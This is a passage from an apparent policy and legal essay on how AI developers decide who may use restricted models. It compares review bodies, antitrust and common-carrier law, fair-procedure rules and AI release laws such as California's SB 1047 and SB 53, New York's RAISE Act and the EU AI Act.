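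Applicants can wait just as long for a first answer. In September 2007 two campaign groups asked the EPA to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. After the agency had missed several of its own target dates, a court ordered it to decide by March 2017, and it refused the request by that deadline.

### Reversal rates in merits tribunals and platform disputes

A merits tribunal can replace a refusal with its own decision, so its reversal rate shows how often applicants actually get a different outcome. In British tribunals, for example, claimants won about 70% of the appeals over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, that were decided at a hearing in 2023–24, according to Ministry of Justice statistics.

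Claimants have won hearings against only about 4 or 5% of all initial decisions that followed an assessment, so it doesn't follow that officials get 70% of claims wrong. Before a hearing, a claimant must ask the benefits department to look at the decision again, and many people give up at that stage or never start. The true error rate could be well above 4 or 5%, since some people with good cases don't appeal, or below it, since tribunals make mistakes too.

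A tribunal may also reverse a refusal because it has more information than the official had. A claimant who wrote "I can cook" on the form may explain at the hearing that she can do it only twice a week and has burned herself. The tribunal is right to change the decision, but the official may have judged the form reasonably. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can also consider events since the refusal. It can make a decision on terms that both sides have agreed, without anyone finding that the agency was wrong. Its cases range from visas to disability support, so a reader could learn little about any one kind of refusal from a single reversal rate for all of them.

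Private companies face a weaker form of merits review under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. If a platform removes a user's post or account, the user can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. The body reviews the content and decides whether the platform applied its rules correctly. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

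Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, reported a much higher rate in its first transparency report, having overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions. But that total included default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform fails to supply the disputed content. These decisions don't show whether the post broke the rules.

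Defaults can greatly distort the overturn rate. Suppose that a body decides 1,000 disputes and overturns the platform in 750. If 500 of those 750 were defaults, the body examined the content in only the remaining 500 disputes and overturned the platform in 250 of them, or 50%. The 50% rate is the better measure of how often the platform misjudges content, while the 75% rate measures how often users win on paper. Neither rate measures how many posts went back up, because the platform may ignore the decision.

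A dispute body for AI access would face the same difficulty. If a developer withheld its file on a refused security firm, the body could rule for the firm by default. The developer would have little reason to comply with a default ruling, and the public would not learn whether the firm was safe to admit. The body should publish default rulings separately and report how many of its decisions the developer carried out.

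### Laws that only require a plan

Procedural duties can also change behaviour without any dispute. During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. The laws generally did not require a factory to cut its use by a set amount or to carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the environmental economist Lori Bennear tested whether these laws had any effect.

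Bennear compared changes in releases in states that had adopted a planning law with changes in states that had not, using annual reports from just over 31,000 plants to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database. Simply comparing releases before and after a law would have been misleading, because factories across the country were cutting their releases anyway. If a plant's releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 under a planning law while those of a similar plant in a state without one fell from 100 to 80, the estimated effect of the law would be 20 tonnes, not 40.

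Plants with a planning requirement cut their releases by about 30% more than the comparison implied they would have without it. They were also more likely to report measures that prevent pollution at its source. The effect seemed to fade after about six years, perhaps because managers had found the easy savings in the first few rounds of planning.

The method depends on the two groups of states having followed similar trends without the laws. A state whose voters cared more about pollution might have passed the law and also pressed its factories in other ways. Factories also reported their own releases, and those below a threshold did not have to report, so a plant could drop out of the data while still polluting. Bennear checked whether the laws had made plants less likely to report. Her study still has a comparison group, which the court studies lack.

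Planning probably worked partly because factories had something to gain from it, so the law only had to get them to pay attention. For example, a manager who measures how much solvent leaves through the chimney may find that recovering it saves money.

### What a developer can learn from this

Some wrongful refusals of access to AI models also come from inattention. In the earlier example, an employee turned down a security contractor without noticing that the manufacturer had agreed to the publication of its engineer's exploit code. The developer gained nothing from that mistake, and a duty to record the evidence for and against each applicant might well have prevented it. Bennear's results suggest that such a duty can work even if nobody outside the company can overturn its decision. They give much less reason to expect it to help when the developer benefits from refusing, for instance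 because the applicant competes with one of its large customers.

The studies of courts are harder to apply to AI developers. An agency that repeats an unlawful decision can end up back in court, and its opponent usually has a lawyer who will notice. Glicksman and Hammond suspect that without a specific, enforceable order, agencies have almost as much freedom after losing a case as they had before it. An AI developer that reviews its own refusals is under no such order, so it may have similar freedom. The English figure of 30 favourable decisions out of 34 is therefore not a reliable forecast of what internal reconsideration would achieve.

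Repeat applicants give a developer a reason to take reconsideration seriously, even without a court. Walker and Saywell argue that sending cases back can improve a whole system, because an agency that has to redo its faulty work has a reason to train its staff and clarify its guidance. If the reviewer fixes each case instead, the agency can go on making the same mistake. A developer that expects the same security firms to apply for each new model is in a similar position. One careless rule about published exploit code could force it to repeat dozens of reviews, and correcting the rule would also help firms that never complained.

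Some evidence suggests that repetition has this effect on public bodies. Bondy and colleagues found 14 cases in their sample in which prisoners had challenged the Parole Board, which decides on early release, for refusing them an oral hearing. Eight of the challenges succeeded. A barrister who had defended several of the cases expected them to lead to more hearings, and the Supreme Court soon afterwards held that the board should normally hold an oral hearing. Earlier research also linked legal challenges to later improvements in English and Welsh councils' official performance scores, although councils already improving may have responded better to being sued.

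Speed matters more for AI access than it did in most of these cases. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so a new decision that took 1.6 years would concern a model the applicant probably no longer wanted. A developer's reviewer who sends a refusal back should set a deadline in days, name the evidence that the first employee missed and assign the file to someone else. If the applicant has applied for a newer model by then, the corrected finding should carry over to that application.

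A developer could also measure whether giving specific reasons helps refused applicants gain admission later, which the court studies could not. It could take refused applicants whose files raise no suspicion of misuse, send specific reasons to a randomly chosen half and its usual short reply to the rest, and count how many in each group it had admitted three months later. Because the groups would be chosen at random, any large difference between them would come from the reasons. The developer would have to send full reasons to the second group at the end of the three months, so that no honest firm lost its chance to correct a mistake. If the admission rates were the same, the refusals may have been sound, or the reasons too vague to answer. A second employee could reread a sample of the files to determine which explanation was right.

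## Laws that can override a private refusal

Courts and legislatures have limited a private company's freedom to choose its customers, mostly when the company controls something other people badly need. Competition law can help an applicant whose exclusion weakens competition. Some older duties, such as those of railways and innkeepers, protect anyone refused without good reason.

To see whom each exception helps, suppose a developer uses a restricted model to run a service that scans customers' software for flaws, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. A security company that sells a competing scanner applies for access to the model itself, and so does a hospital that wants to test its own systems. The developer refuses both, saying the model is too dangerous to share more widely.

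### American law on refusing rivals

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. A refusal to sell can break this law, but rarely does. In Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp. (1985), the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, withdrew from a joint six-day pass with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court inferred that the company was giving up sales to weaken its rival, and upheld damages of $7.5 million.

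The Court was much less sympathetic in Verizon v. Trinko (2004). Telecoms law required Verizon to let competitors use its telephone network, and one competitor's customer complained that Verizon had deliberately given competitors poor service. The Court found no antitrust violation, partly because Verizon had never chosen to sell this access and regulators already policed it. Hovenkamp explains in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that lower courts have since made such claims almost impossible to win. Many require proof that the defendant ended a voluntary, and so presumably profitable, arrangement with the rival. A few ask instead whether the refusal would make economic sense if it did not harm the rival. As of 2022, Hovenkamp knew of no plaintiff who had won a final judgment since Trinko.

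Suppose the security company would pay $2 million a year for access that costs the developer $1.2 million to provide. The developer gives up $800,000 a year by refusing. If it expects to earn $3 million from customers who leave the weakened company, and has no other reason to refuse, the refusal pays only because it harms a rival. But if vetting the company and insuring against misuse would cost another $1 million, refusing makes financial sense even if no customers switch.

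A developer can therefore defend itself with any genuine business reason, such as fear of being blamed for a cyberattack. The security company would need evidence that the reason was false, for instance that the developer had admitted similar companies that didn't compete with it. A former partner that lost access just after the developer launched its own scanner would have a better case than a first-time applicant, because it could show that both sides had found the earlier arrangement worthwhile. A company that won could get three times its losses and perhaps an order to restore access.

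The hospital has no case, however badly it needs the model. It doesn't compete with the developer, so refusing it doesn't protect a monopoly.

### European law on refusing rivals

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. In Bronner (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The European Court of Justice held that a dominant company had to share such a network only if the applicant could not do business without it, a refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the applicant, and the company had no objective justification for refusing. The small publisher could still sell papers by post and in shops, so its claim was weak.

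The Court relaxed this test in a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make the system work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging points. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the cost of a new template. Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Enel did not have to show that JuicePass would fail without Android Auto. If a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, excluding an app can be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive.

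Google could justify its refusal by showing that a template for JuicePass would compromise the security or integrity of the platform, or that making one was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to make one within a reasonable time, though it could charge a fair price. The dominant company has to prove its justification, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *The CJEU’s Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU* (2025). A shortage of staff or a technical difficulty gives it more time but doesn't excuse a refusal. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), notes that failing to answer a request may suggest that the refusal is unjustified, so a company that ignores the procedure also weakens its defence of the refusal itself.

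Italy's highest administrative court ruled in October 2025 that Google had no objective justification for its refusal, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM’s decision*. The court told the competition authority to recalculate the fine.

The security company would have a better chance in Europe than in the United States if it could show that the developer was dominant. The parties would probably argue first about whether the developer had built the model for others to use. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* describes this test as uncertain and argues that the ruling should not extend beyond digital platforms. A developer that has admitted 200 outside organisations can hardly claim that it built the model only for itself, but it can say that it never offered the model to everyone. If a court applied Bronner instead, the security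 company would have to show that it could not stay in business using any other model, even a somewhat weaker one.

The developer's safety argument also fits the Android Auto ruling imperfectly, because the Court referred to the security of Google's own platform, whereas the developer fears attacks on other people's computers. In Hilti (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns said it had obstructed sales of rivals' nails because they were unsafe. The EU's lower court replied that public authorities enforce product-safety laws, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous. The developer could answer that it is controlling its own model, not a rival's product, and that few countries have an authority that vets the users of hacking tools. A court would probably accept danger to outsiders as a justification, but the developer would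 have to document it well.

Article 102 also bars a dominant supplier from treating similar customers differently if this puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. A private hospital might use this rule if the developer had admitted a competing hospital, but a public hospital with no competitors could not. Banks have a more obvious grievance. Antena 3 reported in *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called in May 2026 for all institutions to have access to Mythos so that they could compete on equal terms, though this was a policy request rather than a legal complaint.

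Giving a rival inferior access can be legally riskier than giving it none, because Bronner's strict test covers only outright refusals, as Kloub and Daïnesi Signoret (2024) explain in *Refusal to Deal in the European Union*. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* describes a possible example. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly reduced the model's performance on tasks related to customers building their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries and rival laboratories from using its models to improve their own, but some app developers suspected that it was saving its best technology for its own products. If a court found Anthropic dominant, the company would need evidence for its stated reason.

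### Should competition law require more sharing?

The legal scholar Zapata Sevilla argues in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* that courts should be very reluctant to order access to such models. Companies pay to develop expensive models partly because they hope to use them to enter other markets. A duty to share would increase competition in those markets now but reduce the reward for building the next model. Some argue that big technology companies have already earned enough from their monopolies to cover the cost. Zapata Sevilla replies that these companies also lose money on failures such as Windows Phone, so a court cannot assume they have earned enough.

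He would encourage voluntary licensing first. He accepts that indispensability may be too strict a condition for digital markets, but he would compensate for relaxing it by focusing on the company's reasons for refusing. A refusal would be unlawful only if objective evidence showed that its sole plausible purpose was to exclude competition. A developer with a real safety concern could still lawfully refuse access, even if it also wanted to protect its scanner from competition. Since almost any restricted model raises some real concern, very few refusals would be open to challenge.

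Hovenkamp argues instead for reviving part of the duty to deal. He imagines a company that has the only satellites providing fast internet to rural areas. Ordering it to let rivals use the satellites to sell internet access would destroy much of its reward for launching them, so Hovenkamp would generally allow it to refuse. But if the company blocks other companies' internet telephone services so that customers have to buy its own, it is using one monopoly to create another. He would let courts condemn the blocking if it closed off an appreciable part of the market for those services.

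A rival laboratory that wants to copy a restricted model is like the company that wants to share the satellites, while the scanner company is like a blocked telephone service. The developer could still charge the scanner company for using the model, so it would keep most of its reward for building the model. Hovenkamp's approach seems better suited to this dispute than Zapata Sevilla's because it lets a court examine a mixed motive. It would still need to allow a safety defence, because the model, unlike a telephone service, could break into a hospital's network.

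Some scholars want broader duties because they think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that this is so because training a leading model costs a lot, while answering one more question costs little. A company with many users can also collect more data, improve its model and attract still more users. Their proposed remedies include regulating prices and creating public alternatives.

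Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, argue that a company can train a model as good as the leader's about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They add that developers now improve models mainly by building virtual environments where the models practise hard problems, so a large user base gives less of an advantage. They would leave even a company with market power alone for now, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages innovation.

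Their argument against permanent price regulation is convincing, but it is a weaker answer to the hospital. A market can be competitive over five years and still leave one company with the only suitable tool for six months, and attackers may find the hospital's flaws in that time. Competition law would be far too slow to help. Enel asked for access to Android Auto in September 2018, and the last Italian ruling came seven years later.

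### Lawsuits in 2026

The competition cases of 2026 involve markets related to restricted models, but none directly tests a developer's refusal to admit an applicant. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American inquiries into the chip designer Arm and into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. These inquiries concern the supply of chips and the distribution of open models.

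On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed Buist v. Anthropic in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of their products, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between companies. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

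American courts judge joint refusals much more strictly than individual ones, and safety may not excuse them. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap designs would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Several developers that agreed to exclude a security company would therefore face greater legal risk than one developer that excluded it for the same reason.

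Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the US government in June over losing access to Fable 5, the model on which it had built its platform, after the government's export-control order. MLex reported that the complaint relied on a contractual right to use the model. Neither the hospital nor the security company has such a contract.

### The common carrier's duty to serve

At common law, innkeepers, ferrymen and later railways had to serve anyone who could pay, on reasonable terms. A railway could turn a passenger away if the train was full, or refuse explosives if it didn't normally carry them. If it refused a customer without a good reason, the customer could sue for damages. Congress imposed a similar duty on American telephone companies in 1934, and regulators could order them to provide service.

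This duty doesn't depend on competition, so the hospital could rely on it as easily as the security company. But it applies only to businesses that offer to serve the public. In a 1976 case about radio services, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal with each customer. Developers make such decisions when they run a restricted access programme. Even a public model would probably be subject to the duty only if a legislature said so. A statute that copied the old definition would give developers a reason to vet everybody, since vetting would free them from the duty.

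A duty to serve can coexist with refusals on safety grounds. Airlines are common carriers, but US law lets them refuse a passenger who they decide might endanger the flight. In Williams v. Trans World Airlines (1975), a passenger sued after the airline refused to fly him from London to Detroit because of warnings from the FBI. The court applied reasonableness review to a private company, asking whether the decision was reasonable on the facts the airline knew at the time, and ruled for the airline. Under the same rule, a developer could refuse the hospital if it had evidence that the hospital's accounts were easy to steal, without having to show that anyone was planning to steal them.

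### Fair procedure in California

In Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. (2000), an insurer removed the obstetrician Louis Potvin from its list of preferred doctors. His contract allowed either side to end the arrangement without giving a reason. Potvin said that other insurers and medical groups then dropped him too. California's Supreme Court held, four to three, that an insurer owes a doctor fair procedure under the common law if it is so powerful that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in an area. The Court sent the case back to decide whether the insurer was that powerful. It also held that the contract could not take away the right to fair procedure.

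A company with this duty needs a rational reason for excluding someone and must use a fair process, which usually means telling the person the reason and letting them respond. The company doesn't have to hold a trial. In Boermeester v. Carry (2023), the same court decided that a private university could expel a student for misconduct without letting him cross-examine witnesses at a live hearing. A court can order a new decision if the process was unfair, and the applicant may win more if the reason itself was irrational.

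Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so an applicant might try this argument against them. A court would first have to extend it from doctors, professional societies and similar bodies to software. The security company could say that clients now expect scans by the best model and that it can't practise its trade without one. This would be hard to prove while the public models remain good substitutes for much of the company's work. Its case would be stronger if other developers automatically turned away anyone the first had refused, much as other insurers dropped Potvin.

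The hospital would find it harder to show that a refusal kept it from practising medicine, because it can treat patients without the model. Neither applicant could override a genuine safety concern. But a developer would have to state the concern and let the applicant answer it, which could be enough to correct a mistaken refusal. A clause reserving "sole discretion" might not exempt the developer from doing so.

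### Compulsory patent licences

A government can sometimes let a company use a patent without the owner's consent. International trade rules generally require the company to first seek a licence on reasonable terms, though governments can waive this in an emergency. The owner is paid and can ask a court or another higher authority to review the decision.

In 2012, India granted the Indian company Natco a compulsory licence to make sorafenib, a cancer drug patented by Bayer. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's supply, and Natco offered it for about 8,800. The patent office found that Bayer wasn't meeting the public's reasonable needs, was charging an unaffordable price and wasn't making enough use of the patent in India. It required Natco to pay Bayer a 6% royalty, which an appeal board raised to 7%. Although Natco was Bayer's competitor, the grounds for the licence concerned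 patients, so a law of this kind can override refusals that have nothing to do with excluding rivals.

A similar licence would be of little use to the security company or the hospital. Natco needed only permission, because it already knew how to make sorafenib. A restricted model depends on weights and training methods that the developer keeps secret, and a patent licence doesn't oblige the owner to hand these over. Zapata Sevilla raises the possibility of compulsory licences for AI models in some fields, but notes that alternative models may make them unjustifiable. A law that forced a developer to deliver the weights would also give the hospital much more than it needs, since the developer could no longer monitor or withdraw the model.

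### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data that a large online platform would prefer to withhold. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must help people understand the risks these services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content, or assess what platforms do about those risks.

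The researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them. If it approves, the regulator in the country where the platform is based sends the platform a formal request with a deadline. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It can't refuse on these grounds without proposing another way to give the researchers what they need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide whether to change the request. A platform that disobeys can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

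This gives the regulator more power over access than the outside bodies that hear users' disputes with platforms, because those bodies' decisions are not binding. The regulator can also grant access with restrictions. For example, if a platform objects that copying its records would expose trade secrets, the regulator could let the researchers analyse them in a secure facility without taking copies.

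The security company would fail the requirement to be independent of commercial interests. The hospital might count as a research organisation, but it wants to repair its systems, not study a platform's effects on society. In any case, Article 40 gives access to data, not to a model, and a programme with a few hundred vetted users is far too small to qualify. The EU's AI Act is more relevant. Report noted in *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) that the AI Office was due in August 2026 to gain the power to demand access to models. The office can use this power to assess risks, but not to give other applicants access.

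### Which laws reach a refusal on safety grounds

| Law | The rival security company | The hospital | Effect of a safety reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal to deal | Possible claim against a monopolist, but very hard to win | No claim | A genuine reason defeats the claim | Triple damages, perhaps an order to deal |
| EU Article 102 | Possible claim against a dominant developer | Only if unequal access harms it as a competitor | The developer must prove the danger | Fine and an order to give access |
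| Common carriage | Not while the developer vets each user | The same | Airlines need a reasonable basis for refusing | Damages or an order to serve |
| California fair procedure | Possible if refusal keeps it from its trade | Unlikely | The reason must be rational and open to reply | Usually a new decision |
| Compulsory patent licence | Permission, but no model | The same | The authority can weigh it | Licence in return for payment |
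| Article 40 | Excluded by its commercial interest | Only for research on platform risks | The regulator decides | Data, with fines for disobedience |

Competition law applies only to refusals that exclude rivals or distort competition. American courts would examine a safety reason mainly to see whether it was a pretext. European courts would require a dominant developer to prove the danger, but only after someone had shown harm to competition. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed the hospital was a security risk would face little risk of liability under either system.

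Common carriage, fair procedure and Article 40 apply to refusals on safety grounds, because an outsider can examine the danger even when the refusal doesn't exclude a rival. Compulsory licensing can also override a refusal for the public's benefit, but it is designed for inventions that others can copy. None of these laws clearly gives the hospital access to a restricted model today. Without new legislation, the hospital's best chance is probably for a California court to extend Potvin, and even then it might get only an explanation and a chance to reply.

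## Legal standards for the decision to release

Although a refused applicant thinks the developer was too cautious, legislators have mostly worried about developers not being cautious enough. Nearly all the new law on advanced AI models concerns decisions to release them. Lawmakers in California and New York tried to ban developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Both states settled for requiring developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it.

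An invented case shows how much that choice matters. A developer tests a new model on volunteers with some training in biology and finds that 10% of them can work out how to grow a dangerous virus without the model, compared with 15% who can with it. The developer adds safeguards, which its own testers get past in three days, but still releases the model to the public.

### Regulation by required planning

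The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described laws of this type in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Management-based regulation requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. American seafood processors, for example, must work out where contamination could enter their plants, set limits such as a maximum storage temperature, and record whether they kept to them. Regulators can instead prescribe a method, for instance by telling carmakers to fit seatbelts, or a result, such as how well a test dummy must survive a crash.

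Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries where firms differ too much to use one method and the regulator cannot easily measure the result. AI development meets both conditions. A safeguard that works on a hosted model may be useless once the developer publishes the weights, and nobody can count in advance the attacks a model will make possible.

The approach works less well when firms gain little from planning properly. The factories in Bennear's study could save money by wasting less solvent, but a developer that finds a danger in its model may have to delay the release while its competitors go ahead. This gives the developer a motive not to look very hard, so the approach depends heavily on who checks the plan.

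### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million of computing power to train. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, developers would have been barred from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bar would also have applied to restricted access and most internal use.

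Under SB 1047, a developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a license, and sent California's Attorney General a statement of compliance up to 30 days after the release. The Attorney General could then have sued for penalties or a court order. An early draft would have added slightly more state oversight by having a new Frontier Model Division review developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

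In the virus case, a judge would have had to decide whether the added risk was unreasonable. The developer might have argued that the model also helped thousands of vaccine researchers, or that a competitor's model gave the same help. This would have resembled merits review, except that the state would have requested it instead of an applicant. If the developer had published the weights, an order to withdraw the model would have come too late.

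The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care. In deciding whether a developer had done so, a court could have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether staff had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Good procedure would have helped the developer's defence but not guaranteed its success.

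The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought these requirements were not onerous, since they affected only models that cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, *Zooming in on AI*, 2026). The law does not bar developers from releasing models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer decides which abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it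 reviews its precautions when deciding whether to release a model. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The developer in the virus case could comply with SB 53 by reporting its results honestly, as long as its framework allowed the release. If it had promised never to release a model whose safeguards failed within a week, releasing this one would break the law. Published access criteria can limit a developer's decisions in the same way. But the developer sets these limits and can change them. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a changed framework and a justification, so it could drop the promise and release the model before publishing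 either.

SB 1047 required each protocol to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a developer can make vague commitments.

SB 53 also covers fewer cyberattacks than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 would also have counted attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model had given precise instructions. If an attacker closely supervised a model like Mythos Preview throughout, the harm might fall outside SB 53 however large it was.

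The penalties also differ greatly. For a model trained with $200 million worth of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $60 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer than California to keeping a bar on release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) called these the Act's two substantive obligations, in a law otherwise mostly about transparency.

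The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the bar as strict liability, which normally means liability without fault. The label fits imperfectly because a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and the developer could have pointed to its precautions and the model's benefits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the bar and copied most of California's framework duties. They also removed the separate duty to install safeguards. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's because it requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". A new state office can also add reporting requirements.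 The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Under the new text from the New York State Senate, the only remaining condition on deployment is that a large developer must first file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. New York could therefore penalise a developer for releasing a harmless model without filing the statement, but not for openly releasing a dangerous model that the developer's own framework allowed.

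| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on dangerous releases | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Developer must publish and follow it | Required before deployment | Developer must publish and follow it |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | None |
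| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order against a release | Attorney General could seek one | No provision | Attorney General could seek one | No provision |

The text New York passed in 2025 contains no annual audit requirement, although Cooley lists one among the duties the state removed. Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with its safety framework, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The state will receive the full report, and the public will receive a redacted summary.

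TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). How subjective those determinations are will depend on the developers' frameworks. An auditor can easily confirm that a developer ran the 50 simulated attacks it promised, but if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate. Developers can largely avoid this problem by making promises that others can check.

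### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power over releases than any of the state laws. It places special duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold covers more models than the American one, which is ten times as high (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

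Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by simulating attacks on it, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

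The EU AI Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers should decide this. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and explains at which tier the risk would become unacceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

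The developer in the virus case would have trouble meeting the safety margin, because its safeguards lasted only three days. It might still have set its tiers so high that a rise from 10% to 15% did not matter. But it would have to justify those tiers in a report to the Commission's AI Office and explain why it considered the model's risks acceptable, whereas California requires no comparable argument.

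The European Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate the danger itself, for instance after a warning from the EU AI Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

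A developer can also avoid these duties by not offering the model in Europe. The stricter the Commission is about releases, the more attractive that option becomes. If a developer takes it, European applicants lose access without anyone having assessed their requests.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far preferred promises to legislation. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to displace state AI laws, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provided for voluntary government testing of models before release. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

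*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of oversight that the companies promised. The first is internal controls to monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. The companies also promised to fix the problems these checks reveal. The paper mentions no level of risk at which a company would have to hold a model back.

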